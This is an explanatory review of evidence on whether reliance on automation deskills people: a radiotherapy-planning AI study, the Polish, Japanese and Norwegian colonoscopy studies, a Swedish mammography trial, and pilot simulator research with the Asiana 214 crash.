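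Radiotherapy planners try to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around it. A radiation oncologist directs the patient's care, a medical physicist looks after the machines, and a dosimetrist designs the treatment plan. RadPlan, a commercial product, produced a first draft of the plan for them to review and adjust.

The study had 42 participants: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops at intervals through the year. They also ran 52 think-aloud sessions, in which they watched people describe their thoughts while using the tool.

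With RadPlan, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better by the hospital's usual measures. But some dosimetrists explored fewer alternatives. One who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version, and told the researchers it was tempting just to accept that version. By about the third month, people were also complaining that their intuition was getting rusty. A senior oncologist said that an inner alarm about bad plans now went off less often.

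Staff cut back on checking only for some cases. Even sceptics thought it reasonable to trust RadPlan with simple tumours and standard treatments, and they paid closer attention to unusual cases. This could be a sensible way to divide their effort, much as the reader in the earlier example checked the scans most likely to contain missed lesions. However, Ehsan and colleagues found that less experienced staff sometimes felt too secure with complex cases as well.

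By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal workshop exercise, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without the AI. The dosimetrists managed it, but reportedly took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. One participant described unlearning some optimisations, though the paper labels this speaker with a physicist's code.

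This suggests deskilling, but the evidence is weak. Nobody had measured the dosimetrists' unassisted performance before RadPlan was introduced, and the paper gives no times for the exercise. The claim that manual planning took "longer than it used to" therefore relies on memory, and an ordinary manual plan may feel slow after months of fast AI planning. The questions may also have influenced the answers. Interviewers asked people how sharp their intuition felt and looked for signs that they were approving plans more quickly, and the workshops brought the same colleagues together to discuss what they might be losing.

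Ehsan and colleagues report no measured error rate either. They say that no errors occurred when dosimetrists first began to explore fewer alternatives, and they describe no harm to a patient at any stage. But participants later recalled near-misses, and one oncologist said that in a single month staff had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. Staff were still catching errors, but it is unclear whether they caught a larger or smaller share than before, because the number they missed is unknown.

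### Slower staff or a bigger workload

One dosimetrist said that without RadPlan, "I'd struggle to keep up with the caseload", and added that they had become slower. These are separate problems, because a team can fall behind without the software even if nobody has lost any skill. Suppose a team used to complete 100 plans a week, and the software cuts the time per plan by 15%. If the hospital fills the spare time with new patients, the team now completes about 118. When the software breaks down, the team can complete only 100 a week, and about 18 patients have to wait.

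There were signs of workflow lock-in without deskilling at the hospital Ehsan and colleagues studied. They mention that faster planning allowed the hospital to treat more patients. When a physicist argued for protected time to practise planning by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another said the board wanted a 20% rise in productivity. The hospital had not yet cut its planning staff, but participants described using records of the AI's mistakes to prevent cuts.

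### Showing colleagues' reasons

Those records came from a display that the researchers added to the tool after staff asked for help in understanding the AI's suggestions and deciding when to rely on them. The display, designed with the participants, appeared beside the AI's dose predictions and showed who had done what on a case, when and why. For example, a colleague's note might explain that a patient's visa had limited the choice of treatment, information that was not available to the AI.

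Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less likely to follow it blindly and taught them where it tended to fail. The display also made it harder for corrections to stay private, whereas the workarounds in the operating room and intensive care had stayed private. The software was part of the fix, but the fix would last only if people kept writing down their reasons.

The display was in use by about the middle of the year, before the dosimetrists reported in month nine that they had slowed down. It may have limited the decline in skills, but this is hard to tell because there was no comparison group without it. The paper does not describe the vendor making any change to the planning model itself. One physicist wanted RadPlan to lower its confidence wherever staff kept overriding it, which suggests that it was not yet learning from their corrections.

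Some staff had already found their own ways to stay in practice. One clinician prepared at least one plan a week without the AI. Another spent a weekly session outlining tumours and organs by hand, and recorded it as quality assurance so that management would accept it. A physicist set up a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. One oncologist treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case with the AI off.

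The coffee bet is clever because people have to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, and then they immediately find out how far apart the two were. But it rewards them for predicting the AI, including its mistakes. Manual planning takes more time, but it is better practice for when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

Only a minority did any of this, and the hospital did not organise it. Ehsan and colleagues later asked seven clinicians and administrators who were new to the study to work through a scenario about RadPlan. The group proposed a second reviewer for high-risk plans and monthly drills without the AI. They thought these measures would help, but nobody tested whether the measures preserved skill.

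### Why fear is not a measure of loss

Clinicians worry about losing skills even where nobody has reported a decline. Several clinicians interviewed about TREWS feared that relying on automated systems could erode their abilities. One, speaking about other people, said that many would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". The interviewers had asked whether they had "any concerns about the use of intelligent systems in medical diagnosis", a question that prompts people to think of a concern and is not specific to TREWS.

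Surveys have the same difficulty. Ehsan and colleagues cite a European survey by Stogiannos and colleagues (2025), in which radiographers, the staff who take medical images, reported anxiety about possible deskilling. Such anxiety can be reasonable even if no skill has been lost so far, and someone who has never used an AI tool can share it. The wording of the question therefore matters. "Are you concerned that AI could reduce your skills?" elicits a forecast, while "Are you slower without the tool than you were a year ago?" elicits a report of change, though one that still depends on memory.

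People may also fail to notice a real loss of skill. Their results look good while they use the tool, so they have little sign that they could no longer produce them alone. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which people believed they were improving while they became dependent on AI.

Clinicians who fear losing their skills may lose less of them, because worried people may take precautions. Suppose 80% of the staff in one department fear deskilling and therefore do a case without the AI tool every week, while in another department 20% are worried and hardly anyone practises. A survey of fear would make the first department look worse, although its staff would probably do better if the tool failed.

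Surveys should still ask clinicians whether they fear losing skill, because managers can use the answers to find those who would welcome time to practise. A survey could get closer to skill itself by asking how many cases clinicians had done without the tool in the past month. This would not measure skill loss either, but it could help explain a decline found by testing people without the tool, as researchers have done in colonoscopy.

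## Measured performance with and without AI: the colonoscopy studies

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have checked whether this happens. Clinics already record what each doctor finds, and they can easily switch the software off.

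### What the software does and what researchers count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large intestine, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The ethnography *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* describes the tube as about as thick as a finger, with channels for light, air, water and instruments. Air smooths out the lining, and water washes away anything blocking the view. The endoscopist is looking for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer.

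Detection software analyses the live video with a neural network and draws a box on the monitor around anything that resembles a polyp. Some systems can also make a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can help with a polyp that is on the screen but unnoticed, but not with one hidden behind a fold, because the camera never shows it.

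The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. If the endoscopist finds adenomas in 30 out of 100 patients, the rate is 30%, whether each of those patients has one adenoma or five. Hospitals care about the rate because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the endoscopist missed. The rate also depends on the patients, since adenomas are more common in men and older people, so a fall could mean that endoscopists searched less well or that fewer patients had adenomas.

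The adenoma detection rate usually rises in trials when AI is switched on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Those trials measured the endoscopist and the software together, so they cannot show whether unassisted performance has changed.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so their endoscopists still did some examinations without AI. The researchers compared these with examinations from before the software arrived, using about three months of data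 from each period. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give staff time to get used to it.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

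The other results were less clear. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.24, which barely includes zero. Advanced adenomas, which carry the highest risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it. If they were missing more adenomas, most of those were probably lower-risk, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half in the number found per examination.

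Most of the fall came from a few people. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A group that has had an unusually good few months tends to do less well afterwards, whatever happens in between.

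### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

It is hard to attribute deskilling to lack of practice, because the endoscopists still performed 648 of the study's 1,382 examinations in the second period without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months and thought they might just have changed their habits.

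Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. An endoscopist like this still has the skill, and might do as well as ever if told that the examination was a test. The researchers did not have data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the lining while withdrawing the scope. It could have provided a clue, because someone who is trying less hard may finish sooner.

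Two letters to the journal discussed where the endoscopists' attention might have gone. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists leave some of the watching to the software and concentrate on exposing more of the lining and judging which growths matter. They wrote that the Polish study shows this already happening. That claim is too strong, because nobody measured what the endoscopists were attending to. If they had been exposing more of the lining, they would probably also have found more with AI than they did before it was introduced, but they did not.

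Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried, citing an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance while the software was on. They took this to mean that endoscopists were waiting for the software to draw boxes instead of searching. They also noted that current devices do not warn endoscopists who expose too little of the lining or withdraw the tube too fast. But the experiment did not show whether endoscopists keep searching less after the software is turned off, which would have to be true for reduced searching to explain the Polish result.

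The patients may have changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani thought the extra work might have tired the doctors, but this is uncertain because the study did not count the screening examinations that had stopped. The change in patients seems more likely to matter. The median age in the examinations without AI fell from 62 to 59, but the share of men rose, which should have increased detection. The researchers adjusted for age group and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

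Zhou also complained that the paper does not describe in detail how patients were included. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the first period, which are surprisingly similar numbers if these were all the eligible patients over three months.

In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 28.4% before they had any AI software. If AI had increased detection by about a fifth, as in the pooled trials, the rate should have been about 34%. Detection therefore seems to have been about a quarter lower than expected on days with AI too. Patients with fewer adenomas, a general loss of skill or a rushed schedule would each explain this shortfall, but making less effort only on days without AI would not.

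This check depends on the software working as well in everyday practice as in trials, but many observational studies have found no benefit from it. If the software had no effect at these centres, the fall on AI days was only about three points, which could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that if endoscopists who also use AI do worse than usual without it, trials comparing performance with and without AI will make AI look better than it is. In their data, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Zhou replied that applying this argument to the earlier trials would require checking whether the endoscopists working without AI in each trial had been using it at other times. In their answer to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials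 to establish whether the effect is real.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed the detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The analysis covered 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53. In *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference report on the same study, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) explain that they matched patients by age, sex, reason for the examination and how clean the bowel was.

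The researchers tracked performance over time with a cumulative sum, a running score that goes down when an endoscopist finds an adenoma and up when they do not. A falling line means better detection than the standard requires. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

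In this study, as in the Polish one, endoscopists moved between examinations with and without AI. If having AI some of the time makes people careless the rest of the time, three years should have been long enough for that to show. However, people may improve over three years for other reasons, and every endoscopist in the study had access to AI, so there was no group to show what would have happened without it. The running scores also used only examinations done after the software arrived, so a quick drop in the first few weeks that then levelled off would be harder to see than a steady decline. The matching made patients in the two kinds of room similar, but it did not necessarily make the patients of 2021 similar to those of 2023.

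An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software. It also wrongly describes the fall in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after it was completely removed. The endoscopists did 5,013 examinations in total. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The national registry records this without waiting for a laboratory to identify the polyp.

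The inexperienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after AI was removed. The experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used AI was statistically significant.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Adenoma detection rate | Adenoma detection, as a running score | Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
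| Availability of AI during the unassisted examinations | Off that day, on other days | In other rooms | None |
| Exposure to AI | About 3 months | Up to 3 years | On average about 93 examinations per inexperienced endoscopist and 181 per experienced one |
| Experience | 19 endoscopists, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 53 endoscopists, no novices | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Patient mix | Diagnostic patients; national screening stopped partway through | About two-thirds screening or stool-test patients; similar in both kinds of room | Mostly patients with symptoms; fewer with bowel inflammation in the last phase |
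| Statistical power | No advance calculation; 795 and 648 examinations | 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without | Enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, except for inexperienced endoscopists in the last phase |
| Change without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over time | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

The Norwegian study is the best test of lasting skill loss. Its experienced endoscopists each did about 181 examinations with AI. The Polish analysis includes only about 39 per endoscopist, though the endoscopists will have done others that the analysis left out. If 39 were enough to damage a skill, 181 should have caused a measurable decline. A rough calculation from the Norwegian counts puts the change for experienced endoscopists between a fall of 4.9 points and a rise of 2.7. A lasting fall of six points is therefore unlikely, but a fall of three points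 would fit both studies.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian study did not count adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, so endoscopists could have become worse at finding them without affecting its results. It did count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer, which the Polish study left out. Levartovsky and Kopylov had worried about these lesions in particular, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any deskilling might be worse for them because they take more effort to spot.

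The result for inexperienced endoscopists is harder to interpret. They did only 476 of the 688 examinations planned for the last phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer. Their patients in that phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding a polyp more likely. Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.03 for this group, adjusted for which endoscopist did the examination but apparently not for these differences between patients. The result could therefore hide a small loss of skill, or a gain, since the phases were spread over about a year and a half on average and these endoscopists were presumably still learning anyway.

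Averages can hide opposite changes in individuals, as in the model by Frigerio and colleagues. Three of the six experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, and three found them more often. One endoscopist's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, but this could be due to chance, even with more than 200 examinations in each phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both the Polish result and their own Norwegian result could be right. Endoscopists might perform worse without AI while they still use it in other examinations, then recover once it is permanently withdrawn. The Norwegian study cannot rule this out because it has no examinations without AI from the period when AI was in use. The Japanese study has such examinations and found no decline, which is evidence against the idea, but not decisive because the study had no comparison group.

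Neither study can establish whether Poland's patients changed. But the fall appeared during a national suspension of screening and did not appear in two places without a suspension, which is at least a reason to suspect that the patients changed. On the present evidence, a lasting loss of skill looks like the least likely of the three explanations. Temporary carelessness and a change of patients both remain possible, and they could have happened together. Yuichi Mori co-authored the Polish and Norwegian papers and the conference report from Japan, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

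A trial could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which endoscopists get AI, then measuring everyone without it over the same months. Any change in the patients would affect both groups. Budzyń and colleagues call for a similar design, a randomised crossover trial in which each endoscopist would work both with and without AI.

These three studies mostly concern people who could already find polyps. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to endoscopists trained conventionally, once both groups were working independently. Those trained with AI scored better on quality measures. This is some evidence against the fear that people who train with AI never acquire the skill, but there were only six endoscopists, so a couple of talented people in one group could account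 for the difference.

### The argument over large lesions

The Japanese data also led to a dispute about whether AI makes endoscopists overlook dangerous lesions while they are using it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists found adenomas in more patients with AI, but without it they found more of the larger adenomas, more high-grade ones (those closest to becoming cancer) and more invasive cancers. They suggested that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate would go up while patients became less safe.

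In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group pointed out that the counts were small. Endoscopists found 72 high-grade adenomas with AI and 79 without, and 16 invasive cancers with AI and 31 without. The share of patients with any advanced growth did not differ significantly, at 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, large enough that an endoscopist would rarely need software to see one. The group therefore thought it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching did not capture.

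Part of the disagreement seems to come from what the percentages measure. The reply gives the rates of high-grade adenomas as 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without, but 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%. The reply's percentages make more sense as shares of all the lesions found. Endoscopists found many more small growths with AI, so high-grade adenomas would be a smaller share of the total even if nobody missed any. Per patient, the rates are nearly the same, at 3.1% with AI and 3.4% without.

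Endoscopists found almost twice as many cancers per patient without AI as with it. By a simple calculation, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 100, but Henry and East had picked it out from several comparisons, which makes chance somewhat more plausible. Their explanation also requires endoscopists using AI to have been so distracted that they overlooked tumours two centimetres wide. If staff had sent a few more patients with suspected cancer to the rooms without AI, that would be enough to explain the gap, although nobody has shown that they did.

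Follow-up could resolve this, because if endoscopists using AI really missed about 15 cancers, most of those patients should have come back with symptoms within a few years. Okumura's group agreed that it is still unclear whether AI-assisted detection prevents later cancers, and that longer and larger studies are needed to find out.

### When endoscopists let the software look

These studies record whether the software was on, but endoscopists can ignore the boxes it draws. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about how much of the searching they left to the software. They distinguish "primary delegation", where the endoscopist responds to a box as the first sign of a polyp, from "supervisory delegation", where the endoscopist does the searching and uses the software as a safety net. Some endoscopists delegated little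 or nothing, and none relied on the software alone.

Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, even for tiny polyps that might not matter. Mid-career endoscopists took a while to adapt, then learned to ignore false alarms and consult the software selectively, for example when they were unsure about an area or had lost sight of a polyp. Most of the late-career group found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software, though several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

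False alarms contributed a lot to this. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 per examination, mostly brief ones caused by bowel contents or the look of the lining. An endoscopist can recognise a false alarm by looking at what is inside the box the software draws. But the software draws no box around a polyp it misses, so an endoscopist who waits for boxes will miss it too. Under supervisory delegation, the endoscopist keeps searching the rest of the screen and can still catch it.

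Barkun and colleagues call these patterns tentative because the study had only 13 people spread over three career stages. Still, the patterns suggest a different reading of the Norwegian result. The experienced endoscopists in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to the software, and if they mostly ignored it, losing it would not have hurt their performance. Their results would then be weak evidence about endoscopists who had come to depend on it. This also makes the Polish result puzzling. With nearly 28 years of experience on average, the Polish endoscopists resemble the Canadians who trusted the software least, so one would not expect them to become dependent on it within three months.

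### Better screening results with AI

The strongest evidence that AI can help clinicians find cancer comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They caught 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8%, and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

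None of these figures shows whether the radiologists' skill changed. The 80.5% measures radiologists and software together, so it could rise while the radiologists' own contribution shrank, as in the invented lesion example. The 73.8% measures two readers working without AI, but it covers the whole trial and doesn't compare their performance before and after they began using AI. If some of the same radiologists also read with AI on other occasions, the problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about colonoscopy trials would apply here too.

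Sánchez's review, based on searches in July and August 2026, could include studies from any specialty that tested clinicians without AI after they had been using it. It includes only one, the Polish colonoscopy study. The absence of radiology and pathology studies is weak evidence that none exist, because the review was selective and also left out the Japanese and Norwegian studies, which had already appeared. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, but an experiment on expectations cannot show the effect of years of use.

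AI would also be harder to give up in mammography than in colonoscopy. The Norwegian clinics removed theirs for the study, and Zhou's unit at Stanford did not keep its system after a three-month trial in which endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without. Both could stop using AI easily because the same endoscopist does the examination with or without it. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44.2%. A screening programme that cut its reading staff by the same proportion would need about 79% more reading capacity to return to the old method.

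## Simulator tests and accident investigations: pilots and cockpit automation

Regulators expect pilots to stay able to fly without an autopilot, because a pilot may have only a few seconds to take over from one. A screening programme that gave up its AI, by contrast, would probably have months to recruit more readers. Nearly all the research on whether pilots keep the ability to fly manually concerns conventional automation, which follows rules engineers wrote and does not learn from data.

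This research's findings about people should apply to AI better than its findings about machines. Someone who has not worked out an aircraft's position by hand for years is out of practice, whatever kind of computer took over the job. But when conventional automation does something unexpected, an engineer can usually identify the rule behind it and an instructor can teach that rule. An AI model may be wrong for reasons that nobody can state, so its users can learn less from its errors. Airlines also have regular simulator checks, two pilots in the cockpit and a recorder running on every flight. Few hospitals or offices have anything similar, so their staff may keep up their skills less well than pilots do.

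### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

The researchers compared three levels of automation to test hand-flying. At the highest, the autopilot flew the route and the autothrottle controlled the engines. At the middle level, pilots steered by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and kept the autothrottle. At the lowest, they controlled the aircraft using only the basic instruments. In a separate test, pilots navigated first with the flight management computer, which follows a route entered in advance, and then with radio beacons, which required them to retune the radio at each stage.

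Pilots retained their hand-flying skills fairly well. During arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 with basic instruments alone. These differences were not statistically significant. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

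Pilots hand-flew worst in the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper is unclear about which condition was worse. Its table seems to put the worse result under basic instruments, as one would expect, but its text puts it under the flight director.

Navigation without the computer went much worse, and only one pilot got through it without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it. They remembered how to use the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

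The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would normally alert the crew, then made instruments fail. The altimeter and heading faults affected only the pilot's own display, so a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit. During the airspeed fault, every airspeed indicator was wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the wrong reading off course or towards a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
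|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots therefore found it easier to notice a fault than to respond to it. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did check. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots whose airlines had given them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because that practice covered only a few familiar failures.

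Real crews would probably do better than this, because their warnings would usually work and they would have a colleague to help. The copilot in the simulator was working with the researchers and had instructions not to point out problems.

The study also did not measure decline directly, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in hand-flying and beacon navigation, and none had recently practised navigating with beacons alone. Casner and colleagues draw on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-flying held up well, but they became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. That experiment shows loss over time, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether, unlike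 airline pilots.

### Where their minds were

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task in hand, about the flight more generally or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% with the flight director and 7% with basic instruments alone. When they navigated without the computer, the figure was 5%.

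Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills in practice by keeping track of what the computer is doing, and that pilots who don't do this lose those skills.

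This explanation fits Bainbridge's argument that watching is a poor substitute for doing, but the evidence for it is weak. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation could also arise without any loss of skill, because less attentive pilots may both let their minds drift and make more mistakes during the test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record how closely pilots follow the automation now and test their navigation a few years later.

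### Recent practice and fine control

Hand-flying skill looks less durable in *Flying the Needles* (2016), a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. The pilots flew a precision approach by hand, trying to keep two needles centred to stay on the path to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or years since flight school.

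*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains, who had personally made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made an average of 16.6. Partway through the simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director stopped working. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers then exceeded the deviation allowed in a licence test.

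The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016 study partly addressed this problem by including both captains and first officers from each kind of fleet, and the fleet still mattered most. But long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in other ways, including the aircraft they fly, so the study does not completely isolate the effect of practice.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured errors differently. Casner's team counted an error on the approach only when a needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues set the limit at one dot from the centre and also measured how far pilots strayed on average. A pilot could therefore become less precise without making an error by Casner's measure. The studies also made different comparisons. Casner's team found that pilots' hand-flying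 had held up better than their navigation, but had no short-haul group to show whether more practice would have made the hand-flying better still.

Without practice, pilots therefore probably become less precise at hand-flying but make outright mistakes in navigation and diagnosis. Imprecision still matters close to the ground, and pilots may not notice it in themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

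### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of the 291 passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the crew did not realise that the automation, though not broken, had stopped doing a job they were relying on it to do.

The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. The pilot flying, the instructor in the other seat and the third pilot observing all failed to notice the change.

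At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, so it looked normal at a glance. But the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, instead of the roughly 700 needed to stay on the right path. Either sign should have led the crew to abandon the landing. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

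NTSB investigators attributed the crew's poor monitoring of the speed to expectancy (seeing what one expects to see), a heavier workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy and reliance on the autothrottle together come close to complacency as defined earlier, since an autothrottle nearly always holds the speed. The investigators did not say how much each factor contributed.

The investigators put only part of the blame on the crew. They also found that the autothrottle and autopilot were complex and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described them inadequately. In a presentation on *Operational Factors*, NTSB staff noted that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible and that its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. They described the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. It is unclear whether those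 skills had faded or had never been strong, because the investigators also criticised the pilot's training in visual approaches.

The recommendations were mostly for people to adapt. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB told Asiana to provide for more manual flying in training and normal flights. It also asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require Boeing to develop better training and documentation on the autothrottle's modes.

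### Rules on practising manual flight

US rules require airline pilots to train in certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, recovery from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. For hand flying on ordinary flights, there is only guidance. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) urges airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals, and potentially whole flights, by hand at least periodically. The captain should decide when this is safe, considering the weather, traffic and how tired the crew are. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

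The guidance also addresses a weakness that Casner and colleagues found in training for instrument failures. Pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, so doing them well may reveal little about their skill. The FAA therefore recommends adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director or autothrottle, an exercise that might have helped the Asiana crew.

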